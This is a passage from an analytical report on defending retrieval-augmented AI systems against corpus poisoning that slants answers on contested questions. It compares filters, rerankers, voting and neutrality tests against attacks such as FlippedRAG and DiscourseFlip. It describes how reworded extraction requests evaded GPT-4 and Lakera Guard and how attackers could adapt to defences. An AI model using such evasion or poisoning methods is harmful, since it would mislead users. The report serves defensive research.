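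### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum over all i of ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A filter that removes documents with unusually high perplexity can catch strings of words that an optimiser has put together without regard to grammar. A fluent article against the congestion charge contains no such strings.

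Chen and colleagues found that the perplexity of FlippedRAG's documents was close to that of clean ones. Gong and colleagues found that the perplexity of Topic-FlipRAG's documents overlapped heavily with that of clean ones, so a strict threshold would remove many clean documents and a loose one would miss the attack. Their later test of DiscourseFlip had the same result. Perplexity filtering does work against some attacks. In the DiscourseFlip test, UniC-RAG's documents, which contain injected instructions and unnatural trigger text, stood out clearly.

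PoisonedRAG's documents had unusually low perplexity in the FlippedRAG paper but almost the same perplexity as clean text in the Topic-FlipRAG paper. The likely reason is that a language model wrote the whole text in the FlippedRAG version, while the Topic-FlipRAG version only put a question in front of an existing document. An operator could therefore look for text with unusually low perplexity, but this would also flag machine-written text from honest publishers.

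### Changing the question or hiding words

An attacker's document tuned to one phrasing of a question may be less effective if the system searches for another. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite each question without its original words before retrieval. FlippedRAG's OMSR fell from 63.3 to 40.0 per cent, or from 19 topics to 12. They also report a lower starting figure for this setting, 53.3 per cent, from which the drop would be only four topics.

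The plain one-sided documents lost even more in proportion, falling from 40 to 20 per cent, although nobody had tuned them to the retriever. Rewording the question therefore seems to do more than undo the tuning. It may also change which other documents the system retrieves and what is being asked. A factual question normally keeps its answer when rephrased, but rewording "Should the city adopt a congestion charge?" as "Should the city tax people for driving to work?" could retrieve different pages and invite a different answer. Chen and colleagues do not report how often rewording alone changes the stance when nobody has attacked the corpus, so the size of this effect is unknown.

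DiscourseFlip was less sensitive to rewording. Its documents address many related questions, so a rephrased question often still matches one of them. The share of questions for which a planted document reached the model fell only from 33 to 29 per cent.

Checking the user's input could also block the requests that the FlippedRAG attacker uses to make the system repeat its retrieved passages. The attacker needs those passages to train a stand-in retriever. GPT-4 recognised the original request in 90 per cent of cases, and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, recognised it in every case. After small changes to the wording, GPT-4's rate fell to 10 per cent and Lakera Guard's to zero. Even if a check caught every request, the attacker could still use the untrained stand-in, and attacks that used it shifted 20 to 43 per cent of Llama-3's answers in the earlier experiment.

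Random masking replaces a random share of the words in each document with a placeholder, repeats this to make several copies, and averages the results. This should weaken a document whose rank depends on a few special words. But if the system makes three copies and masks each word with a probability of 30 per cent, a given word disappears from all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent masking, this happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

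FlippedRAG became more successful as masking increased from zero to 30 per cent, and its success dropped clearly only above 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues warn that such heavy masking may also prevent the retriever from ranking ordinary documents accurately. At masking rates below 30 per cent, Topic-FlipRAG still raised the rank of its documents in more than 55 per cent of cases, but Gong and colleagues measured only ranks in that test, not the stance of the answers. DiscourseFlip, which spreads its arguments through the text, continued to shift answers at every masking rate tested.

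### GRADA and the similarity graph

Some systems use a reranker to rank retrieved documents a second time, judging relevance more accurately. This helps little against planted documents, which are designed to be relevant. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested two such rerankers against attacks with false facts in *GRADA*, and the attacks' success rates hardly changed. Gong and colleagues added a second retriever as a reranker, which only slightly reduced Topic-FlipRAG's effect on the ranking.

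GRADA uses a different signal. Zheng and colleagues observed that planted documents often resemble the question closely but have little in common with the honest documents about it. Their method has four steps:

1. The system retrieves at least twice as many documents as it needs, for example ten instead of five.
2. It links each pair of documents with a weight based on their similarity. In the most effective version, w(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0). The subtraction penalises documents that match the question q too closely, and α sets the size of the penalty.
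3. Every document starts with the same score and passes it on to its neighbours in proportion to the weights. The system repeats this until the scores settle.
4. The model receives the five documents with the highest scores.

The third step adapts PageRank, a well-known method of ranking web pages by the links between them. With n documents, the settled scores satisfy

score(i) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × sum over neighbours j of score(j) × w(i, j)/W(j)

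where W(j) is the total weight of document j's links. Suppose the system has four documents and needs three. Three of them are similar to one another, with links of weight 0.6, and the fourth has a link of weight 0.1 to each of the others. The first three then score 0.30 each and the fourth 0.10, so the system drops the fourth.

If the first three documents give the fee as €5 and the fourth is a planted page that gives it as €15, GRADA is right to drop the fourth. But the first three could also be the car-park company's articles about lost trade, and the fourth the transport office's case for the charge. With the same weights, GRADA would drop the transport office's document, because an honest minority view can be as isolated in the graph as a planted falsehood.

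Zheng and colleagues assume that planted documents are a minority of the candidates, and they planted only one per question. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the answering model, their defence, GRADA, reduced the share of false answers under the PoisonedRAG attack from 55.7 to 3 per cent in one collection and from 46.5 to 8.5 per cent in another.

GRADA was much less effective against DiscourseFlip. It reduced the share of questions for which a planted document reached the model from 62.55 to 41.18 per cent, and the ASV from 42.59 to 30.65 per cent. These starting values are far above those in the rewording test, so the two tests apparently used different questions or settings, and only the proportional changes are comparable. Against Topic-FlipRAG, GRADA reduced the share of questions reached from 36 to 25 per cent, but the ASV only from 16.7 to 15.2 per cent. Removing planted documents evidently does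 not restore the original answers in the same proportion, perhaps because the documents that replace them lean the same way.

### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by isolating the passages and then combining the answers. In its simplest form, the keyword version of their system, RobustRAG, works as follows:

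1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that it does not know.
2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A planted passage can therefore add no more than one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.
3. The software discards keywords that fall below a threshold.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

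Suppose the system retrieves five passages, two of them planted by the car-park company, and the threshold is three. The table gives the main keyword in the answer from each passage, first for the question "How high is the daily fee?" and then for "Should the city adopt the charge?"

| Passage | How high is the fee? | Should the city adopt the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport office | €5 | cleaner air |
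| Encyclopaedia | €5 | fewer cars |
| Shopkeepers | €5 | lost trade |
| Planted page 1 | €15 | lost trade |
| Planted page 2 | €15 | lost trade |

For the fee, the defence keeps "€5", which appears three times, and drops "€15", which appears twice. For the charge itself, it keeps only "lost trade", so the model writes its final answer from the attacker's argument alone. Honest passages outnumber planted ones in both columns, which meets the condition Xiang and colleagues set for a meaningful defence. But the honest passages agree about the fee and disagree about the charge, so on the charge two planted pages and one sincere opponent make a majority.

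Xiang and colleagues can also prove, for some questions, that an attacker with a given number of passages cannot spoil the answer. In a simple vote, for example, the planted passages cannot change the winner if the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead by more votes than there are planted passages. The answer about the fee leads by three, so the attacker's two votes cannot change it. For the charge, one honest passage is in favour, one is neutral and one is against, so the lead is zero and there is no such guarantee. The proof also needs a reference answer to measure quality against, which a contested question does not have.

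On factual tasks, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90 to about 10 per cent, mostly in tests where one passage in ten was planted. On one dataset it answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify that 38 per cent would be answered correctly whatever the attacker wrote. Zheng and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. With one model, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one was up to 21 percentage points lower with RobustRAG's keyword version than with GRADA. Exact matching may undercount correct answers that are put together from keywords.

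FlippedRAG still succeeded under RobustRAG, but less often. Its OMSR fell from 63.3 to 40.0 per cent when the target was support and from 53.3 to 46.7 per cent when it was opposition. The drop for opposition is only two topics, from 16 to 14. The ASV fell much further, from 0.70 to 0.27 for support and from 0.70 to 0.30 for opposition.

In the opposition test, 14 answers moved towards the target by at least one step each, but an ASV of 0.30 over 30 topics is a net movement of only nine steps. Other answers must therefore have moved a total of at least five steps towards support. RobustRAG itself may change answers, because it bases the final answer on a few keywords instead of the passages. If so, the defence causes some of the remaining OMSR. Chen and colleagues measured chance variation only without the defence, so its effect cannot be separated from the attacker's.

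FlippedRAG attributes the attack's remaining success to how opinion is expressed. A passage with a false fact usually contains one wrong name or number, while a slanted passage contains many loaded words, several of which may pass the defence's threshold. This is plausible, but the share of planted passages could also explain the result. FlippedRAG altered at least three documents per topic in a system that normally passed three to the language model, so planted passages may often have outnumbered honest ones. RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover that case, even for facts. Testing contested questions with one planted passage in ten would show which explanation matters more.

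Chen and colleagues tested only the keyword version because the alternative was too slow. In the alternative, the model predicts the next word from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. If the top two words have similar totals, the software uses the word the model would have chosen without any documents. Xiang and colleagues consider this version better for long answers. On a contested question, however, the passages are likely to disagree on the words that determine the answer's stance, which would then follow the model's own leaning.

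### Does voting strengthen the majority?

Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests of DiscourseFlip. They argue that voting favours the evidence that most passages agree on and so amplifies polarisation, but they do not test this.

A simple vote on stance amplifies the majority view. Suppose each answer draws five passages at random and adopts the stance of the majority. If 60 per cent of the passages on a policy oppose it, 68 per cent of the answers will oppose it, and if 80 per cent of the passages do, 94 per cent of the answers will. Voting is meant to have this effect on factual questions, because honest sources tend to agree on the truth and the vote removes stray errors. On a contested question, however, it removes the minority's arguments, even when nobody has attacked the system.

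RobustRAG's keyword version, though, keeps every keyword that enough answers contain instead of voting on the stance, so with ten passages, "cleaner air" and "lost trade" could both survive. It favours arguments that many passages repeat. This hurts a side whose supporters each give a different reason and helps a campaign, which can repeat one argument on many pages.

In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, the net movement towards the attacker's side fell by more than half with RobustRAG, so they do not show that the defence made the attack stronger. But ASV compares answers with and without an attack, so it does not measure whether the defence also made ordinary answers more one-sided. To find out, researchers would have to run RobustRAG and an ordinary system on a clean corpus and compare how well their answers cover both sides.

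### Weighting sources and tracing documents

GRADA and RobustRAG do not account for the reliability of sources, so an anonymous page counts as much as the minutes of a council meeting. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, does account for it. Tran and colleagues describe it as looking for a consistent majority among the retrieved documents and using reliability signals to select evidence.

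Such weights could make it harder to flood a subject with new pages. If the transport office has a weight of 0.9 and an unknown website 0.2, the company needs five websites to outweigh the office. The weights would not help if the company edited a page on a trusted platform, because the text would get the platform's weight. Xiang and colleagues avoid signals such as rank and date because, they argue, attackers can manipulate them.

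Reliability also means less on contested questions. The transport office may be the best source for traffic counts, but it is a party to the dispute over the charge. Giving official sources a high weight would favour the official side. The papers on FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip do not test ReliabilityRAG, so its effect on their attacks is unknown.

Traceback begins after someone notices a bad answer. According to Tran and colleagues, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin (both 2025) look for the responsible documents by examining their rank, relevance and how sensitive the output is to them. ContextCite links individual statements in an answer to the parts of the context that support them. An operator can then remove the documents, but Tran and colleagues call these methods largely diagnostic because users have already read the answer.

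A false fee gives someone a reason to complain, which prompts the operator to look for the source, but a resident who reads a slanted answer may notice nothing wrong. If the operator does investigate, repetition can hide the cause. Suppose three planted pages make the same argument, and the operator measures each page's influence by removing it and regenerating the answer. Each page seems to have no effect because the other two still contain the argument. Even a successful trace identifies only the pages that influenced the answer, so it would flag the residents' group's sincere post as readily as the company's disguised one.

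### Reduced success is not prevention

The table shows the net movement of answers towards the attacker's side for each test with a reported figure. The two papers use different scales for ASV, so only the last column can be compared between them.

| Defence | Attack | ASV without defence | ASV with defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | FlippedRAG, for | 0.70 | 0.43 | 39% |
| RobustRAG | FlippedRAG, for | 0.70 | 0.27 | 61% |
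| RobustRAG | FlippedRAG, against | 0.70 | 0.30 | 57% |
| Rewording | Topic-FlipRAG | 10.2% | 6.4% | 37% |
| Rewording | DiscourseFlip | 19.1% | 14.6% | 23% |
| GRADA | Topic-FlipRAG | 16.7% | 15.2% | 9% |
| GRADA | DiscourseFlip | 42.6% | 30.7% | 28% |

Every defence reduced the movement, and RobustRAG removed more than half of it. To prevent the attack, a defence would have to bring the ASV down to the level of chance, which was between −0.03 and 0.07 for FlippedRAG, and none came close. Chen and colleagues are right to call the defences insufficient, but a defence that halves an attack's effect is worth having if it does little harm to ordinary answers. If rewording and RobustRAG worked independently, using both would leave about a quarter of FlippedRAG's effect. But they may well stop the same attacks, and these papers tested each defence separately.

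The attackers in these tests did not adapt their documents to the defence. Xiang and colleagues point out that many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack against them. The company could, for instance, repeat its chosen keyword on enough pages to pass RobustRAG's threshold. Against such an attacker, the defences could leave a larger effect than the table shows.

The stance measurements may also err in the other direction and understate how well defences work. They all come from papers that introduce an attack, whose authors have an interest in showing that it survives. These authors chose the defences' settings and had no reason to search for better ones. The developers of GRADA and RobustRAG had an interest in showing that their defences work, but they tested them on factual tasks. Neither group has measured how well a carefully tuned defence protects answers to contested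 questions.

Independent benchmarks could answer some of the open questions about how these defences perform. Tran and colleagues report that robustness benchmarks commonly use sets of factual questions, such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and measure accuracy and attack success. SafeRAG comes closer to testing opinion manipulation because it includes soft advertisements, but a defence could score well on it by deleting product names and still let a slanted answer through.

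## What defences against opinion and cognitive manipulation need to do

An operator who defends against false facts knows the correct output. If the fee is €5, the system should report €5. But nobody can look up whether the city should adopt the congestion charge, so to correct a slant, the operator first has to decide what the answer would be without it.

Wu and Saxena avoid having to decide what counts as neutral by defining the harm as a shift away from what the system would have retrieved without the attacker. Researchers can measure that shift because they have the corpus from before and after the attack. An operator may have only the current version, and if the earlier one was also slanted, restoring it would bring back that slant.

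One of their examples shows why an unattacked answer makes a poor standard. The question is whether governments should impose stricter carbon regulations, and the answer they present as clean is that the scientific consensus supports doing so. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, but that agreement doesn't settle how much a country should spend on slowing the warming or which workers should bear the cost.

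### Four standards for a fair answer

The table applies four possible standards to a settled scientific question and to one that depends largely on values.

| Standard | Does human activity warm the climate? | Should the city adopt the charge? | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | Makes a settled question look open | Gives both sides a hearing | Publish enough to count as a side |
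| Weight by evidence | Yes, clearly | Works for traffic and shop takings, not for priorities | Publish one study many times |
| Weight by expert opinion | Yes, clearly | Gives experts' own values extra weight | Invent a consensus |
| Declining to take a side | Withholds a known answer | Leaves the choice to the resident | Make a subject look too controversial to answer |

Giving each side equal space creates false balance when the evidence is lopsided, and it helps an attacker most when his case is weakest. If 97 of 100 studies agree, an answer with one paragraph for each side gives the other three half the text, and a reader may conclude that researchers are split.

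Weighting by evidence avoids that problem, but it requires someone to judge the studies. For operators who can't, expert opinion is a useful shortcut. Transport economists know better than most people how many cars a €5 charge would keep out of the centre, but they have no special authority on whether cleaner air justifies a more expensive drive to a night shift. If 80 per cent of them favour the charge, that figure reflects both their knowledge and their preferences.

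Declining to take a side is appropriate for the last part of the question, provided the answer still gives the facts and the main reasons on each side. The most defensible standard is therefore to weigh evidence and expertise on the factual parts and explain the disagreement on the rest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes close to this. The company wants its model to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Deciding where consensus is lacking is hard, and an attacker can try to influence that decision too.

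An operator could also use users' perceptions to judge whether a model is slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted them. User ratings can reveal a slant that a developer overlooks because they share it. They are less useful against a long manipulation campaign, because people it has already persuaded may see its view as neutral.

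### BiasDef and honest one-sided pages

Wu and Saxena designed a filter, BiasDef, against their own attack. It looks for passages that are unusually relevant and also differ in stance from the rest, using the PS (the position of a text between opposing viewpoints). It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves four times as many passages as it needs, for example 20 instead of 5.
2. The software tries different relevance scores as a dividing line, and compares the PS values below the line with those above it.
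3. It chooses the line at which the two sets of values differ most.
4. It discards everything above the line and passes on the five most relevant of the remaining passages.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all y of L(y) × ln(L(y)/R(y))

L(y) is the share of the passages below the line that have score y, and R(y) is the same share for the passages above it. Suppose the system has found 20 pages about the congestion charge, and the PS is simplified to "for" or "against". Nine of the ten most relevant pages oppose the charge, as do five of the other ten. A line between these two groups gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51. A lower line, with only five pages below it, three of them against, gives about 0.04. BiasDef would choose the first line and discard the ten most relevant pages, including the one in favour.

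This is the right result if the car-park company wrote the nine pages. But the filter would do the same if nine shopkeepers had each described their own losses, because it has no information about who wrote them. It also removes passages when nobody has attacked. On the clean corpus, it lowered the score for how many relevant passages reached the model from 0.64 to 0.56. With a single planted passage, the score was slightly higher, at 0.58 to 0.60, presumably because the filter removed that passage instead of a relevant one.

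With ten planted passages, BiasDef cut their average share of the five places from about 98 to 20 per cent, and reduced the average shift in the answers to about a sixth of what it was without the defence. It removed every planted passage for over 70 per cent of the questions. If that rate also holds with ten planted passages, they still filled an average of about two thirds of the places for the remaining questions. The filter is therefore likely to work completely on most questions but fail badly on some.

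The filter and the measure of success both use the PS, so an independent measure of stance would be more convincing. Wu and Saxena compared the PS with GPT-5.2's stance ratings for 350 passages on 50 questions. The average rank correlation was 0.91, so the two methods put passages in nearly the same order, but this doesn't show where on the scale a balanced passage lies.

They did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. They argue that extreme passages would be easy to detect and moderate ones would have little effect. To avoid both problems, the attacker would need precise knowledge of the honest passages, which they assume he lacks. That may be true for a private database, but on the open web anyone can read the competing pages.

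### Noisy questions and fairness instructions

Wang and colleagues propose a defence in two stages against their attack on social stereotypes. In the first, the software makes several copies of the question's vector, adds random noise to each, and retrieves documents for all of them. It then favours documents that appear often and rank high across the copies, on the theory that a document tuned to one exact vector will not. In the second stage, the software counts statements that support a stereotype and statements that contradict it:

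bias = (supporting − contradicting) / (supporting + contradicting)

The larger the imbalance, the more strongly the prompt instructs the model to be fair. If the answer still resembles the stereotype too closely, the system generates another.

The table shows how often models under attack chose the stereotyped option on gender questions. The rates without a defence are calculated from the improvements that Wang and colleagues report.

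| Model | Questions | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | positive | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | negative | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | positive | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | negative | 100% | 63% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | positive | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | negative | 92% | 44% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | positive | 92% | 45% | 67% |
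| Llama-3-8B | negative | 82% | 56% | 50% |

The two stages together reduced the rate in every row, but in two rows the first stage alone reduced it more. The numbers are also hard to trust. Each question has three options, yet the stereotyped and correct answers add up to 100 per cent in every row, so the rates seem to exclude answers that chose the third option. Fractions such as 7/11 and 5/6 suggest that a typical rate is based on a dozen answers or fewer. The rates without a defence also differ from those in the main attack experiment.

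Wang and colleagues tested the defence only on stereotypes, where it is wrong to presume either sex incompetent. If an operator applied the same count to arguments about a policy, the second stage would aim to give both sides equal space. Four arguments against the congestion charge and one in favour would give a bias of 0.6 and trigger a stronger instruction. The same would happen if four sound studies contradicted one bad one.

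### Retrieving opposing views

A system can also look for variety when it selects documents. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, chooses them one at a time and penalises any that resemble those already chosen:

score(d) = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a chosen document

With λ = 0.5, relevance and novelty count equally. A second report of lost trade would score lower once the first had been selected, which would help the transport office's page. SMART, from 2024, also accounts for conflicts between passages, using a model that predicts whether two passages contradict each other.

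Wu and Saxena tested both methods, and the noisy-question stage from the previous defence, against their attack. The table shows the loss of relevant honest passages, compared with an undefended system not under attack, and the share of the shift in answers that remained. Both columns are calculated from their published figures.

| Method | Relevant honest passages lost | Shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
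| None | 15–98% | 100% |
| Noisy questions | 22–98% | 95% |
| MMR | 47–65% | 68% |
| SMART | 42–65% | 60% |
| BiasDef | 6–25% | 16% |

Selecting for variety helped, but many relevant passages were lost. These methods select texts that differ from one another, and the planted passages differed in evidence and style while sharing a stance. MMR might therefore accept a story about a florist and another about a butcher as two perspectives. These methods can even favour a planted passage that takes an extreme position, because it is unlike the other texts.

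Adding random noise to the question's vector barely helped. Wu and Saxena explain that noise hardly changes the direction of a vector with hundreds of dimensions, so the similarity to the original question stays above 0.9. But in their stated setting the noise is as long as the vector itself, which would lower the similarity to about 0.7. The noise may have been weaker than they intended, so their test may understate how much this stage can help.

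### Neutral wording and protected topics

Gong and colleagues tested two defences designed for opinion manipulation against DiscourseFlip, their attack on networks of related questions. In the first, a language model rewrites each retrieved document in neutral language and keeps its facts. This almost completely stopped UniC-RAG, because the rewriting removed its hidden instructions. It had only a limited effect on attacks that use factual arguments.

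A neutral rewriter would change "a tax on going to work" to "a daily fee for driving into the centre", and would tone down the story of a ruined shop. But if the page reports that 60 shops lost trade and omits the other 140, the rewritten page will omit them too. Rewriting therefore defends against framing and emotional language, but not against selective reporting. It may also remove signs, such as the tone of an advertisement, that would have led a careful model to give the page less weight.

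The second defence is a topic safeguard, a standing instruction to stay neutral on a named topic. It sharply reduced the effect of most attacks, but DiscourseFlip kept about 60 per cent of its coverage and 45 per cent of its ASV. ASV is the more reliable measure because chance inflates coverage.

The safeguard works on questions that are recognisably about the protected topic. If an operator protects the topic of a congestion charge, the safeguard may never apply to a question about delivery costs or parking for nurses. Gong and colleagues recommend extending protection to related questions, and they found about 146 of these per topic. But a model that treats every question about bus fares as politically delicate would be tiresome to use. Operators also have to name topics in advance, and a national provider is unlikely to list one city's road charge.

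### Reporting conflicts and identifying owners

A model can report that sources disagree and explain why, instead of choosing between them. A good answer about the charge might explain that the shopkeepers surveyed takings, that the transport office counted cars, and that both could be right. This helps especially against cognitive manipulation, because the resident can see how the model got from the evidence to its conclusion. The prompt in Wu and Saxena's experiments discouraged such an answer. Repeating their attack with an instruction to describe disagreements would be a simple test of this idea, but neither they nor Gong and colleagues tried it.

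A model can report only conflicts among the pages it retrieves, so if the car-park company's pages fill the top-k, it will have none to report. On a settled question, an attacker could exploit the instruction to report conflicts by planting a few pages that disagree with the rest. The instruction should therefore require the model to report how strong each side's evidence is as well as what each side claims.

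Information about publishers would help with both problems. The system could attach the verified web address, publisher and date to every chunk, along with any "sponsored" label from the top of the page, which could otherwise be lost when the software splits the page. It could also group websites by owner and let each owner fill at most one place. The company's forty disguised sites would then count once, if the operator discovered who owned them. Registration records and shared advertising accounts can reveal a common owner, but probably not one who has taken care to hide the connection.

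The ownership label has to come from the system rather than the page, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested also trusted invented agencies. Verified labels can mislead too. A model may trust the transport office on whether the charge is worthwhile because it trusts the office on traffic. The defence tests on EBI and DiscourseFlip did not include ownership information, so they don't show how much it would help.

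### Monitoring stance

An operator can ask the system the same contested questions every day and record the stance of each answer. The answer to a single question may vary by chance, so small shifts are easier to detect in the average over many related questions. Suppose each answer's stance varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps. If the variations were independent, the average over 146 questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.5/√146 ≈ 0.04 steps, and a shift of 0.15 steps would be clear. DiscourseFlip spreads its influence over many questions so that no single answer looks suspicious, but an average can detect this pattern.

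Answers that share documents are not independent, so the true variation would be larger. Monitoring also detects changes in stance without identifying their cause. The stance may shift because the company published thirty pages or because the city published a damning audit, and someone has to read the new documents to find out which. Monitoring would not detect a slant that was there from the first day.

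### How developers test for neutrality

The large developers have public standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI summarises one of its principles as avoiding "steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for five kinds of bias on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (very biased). One kind, "asymmetric coverage", means emphasising or omitting perspectives where several are legitimate, which is close to what an opinion attack produces. Two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. OpenAI estimates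 that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

The test excludes web search, on the grounds that retrieval and source selection involve separate systems. The scores therefore don't measure how ChatGPT handles slanted web pages.

Anthropic tests even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps both sides with similar depth and quality. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66, although their settings were not all comparable. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its responses. That figure may matter more here than the even-handedness score, because a resident asks one question and never sees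 the model's response to the opposing request.

Here too, the slant is in the request, not in retrieved text. Yet the models often rely on such text. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports that two 2026 models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of test questions about the American midterm elections. Searching is sensible when a user wants a list of candidates, but the test measured only how often the models searched. Either company could add pages to its existing questions, first favouring one side and then the other, and compare the scores.

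Both companies use models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85 per cent. High agreement between models may mean that they are consistent or that they miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the two judges apply the instructions differently, and that Claude puts more emphasis on comparable substance and presentation.

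These commitments don't bind everyone who builds on the models. Businesses that use Claude through its API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, and OpenAI lets developers override most of its guidelines. A campaign group's chatbot can openly argue for the group's side, but a city's information service should not take sides, and it has to set and test its own standard.

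### Warnings, visible sources and the provider's own influence

A standing warning that answers may be slanted doesn't help readers tell which ones are. Most students in the DiscourseFlip study were suspicious of the answers about Joe Biden, but they might have been suspicious of unmanipulated ones too. If a warning makes people equally suspicious of everything, it may help an attacker who wants them to distrust the transport office.

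Links to sources are more specific, but they only help readers who open them. Brookings cites research finding that people were less likely to click on web links when their search produced an AI summary. The answer itself should therefore include the useful information, for example that three of the five pages come from businesses that sell parking. It could also mention a relevant group whose view the system searched for but did not find.

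All these measures also let the provider influence answers. An attacker has to get documents into the top-k one question at a time, but the provider can shift answers for every user at once by changing a threshold, a list of protected topics or the wording of a neutrality instruction. It might do so in good faith. Staff who regard opposition to road charges as fringe, for example, will tend to see pages against the charges as anomalies and pages in favour as normal.

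Governments may also press for a particular idea of neutrality. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that an American executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, although it was unclear how companies could comply. A provider that depends on government contracts has reason to guess what officials would like. Such influence would be easier to detect if providers recorded which passages a filter removed and let outsiders test the filter with the two sides swapped.

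### Requirements and a test

The attacks described earlier imply fairly specific requirements. None of the defences above meets all of them.

| Requirement | Attack or method behind it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one publisher from filling the top-k | EBI, with ten variations on one seed text | The answer is the same whether the publisher posts one page or ten |
| Keep the main honest arguments on each side | FlippedRAG, which displaced opposing documents | The answer covers arguments from a list compiled beforehand |
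| Protect related questions | DiscourseFlip | The average stance over the whole network stays put |
| Count each piece of evidence once | Repetition, which reversed models' preference for credible sources | Confidence does not rise when five sites copy one survey |
| Discount vague claims about experts | The added sentence saying that unnamed experts disagree | Adding the sentence changes nothing |
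| Verify sources outside the text | Invented official labels | A false label has no effect |
| Treat a page's reasoning as the page's opinion | AdversarialCoT | A claim gets the same weight with and without imitated reasoning |
| Leave settled questions settled | EBI's slanted answer on the HPV vaccine | Planted doubts do not become a second side |
| Respond to real evidence | The invented scandal over traffic counts | The answer changes for a documented error, but not for an invented one |

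The last row is needed because a system that never changed its answers would pass the other rows by resisting every attack, but would also ignore a sound new study.

To test a defence, researchers need four answers to each question, from a clean and an attacked corpus, each with and without the defence. Suppose the answers to a set of questions have the following average stances, on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

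| | Clean corpus | Attacked corpus | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| With the defence | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The defence removes 80 per cent of the attack's effect, but it also shifts answers from a clean corpus by −0.20, twice the shift that the attack still causes. Researchers who compared only the defended answers under attack (−0.20) with the original answers (+0.10) would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the attacker. The published test of RobustRAG against FlippedRAG did not include defended answers from a clean corpus.

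The questions should include value disputes, settled scientific matters, and factual disputes in which most of the evidence favours one side. With 300 independent topics, the margin of error on a success rate near 50 per cent is about 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for the 30 topics in the FlippedRAG experiment. The attacks should include attempts to push answers towards either side, and some of the attackers should know how the defence works. Another version of the corpus should contain sincere one-sided pages by different people, to measure how many of these pages the defence discards.

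People who don't know which version they are reading should label a sample of the answers for stance and missing arguments, and at least two models from different developers can label the rest. Researchers should set the pass marks before they see any results, and repeat the clean runs to measure chance variation. To test for cognitive manipulation of readers, researchers would also need to show participants the missing evidence afterwards and record whether the participants accept it. With roughly 300 people per group, this would probably be the most expensive part of the test.
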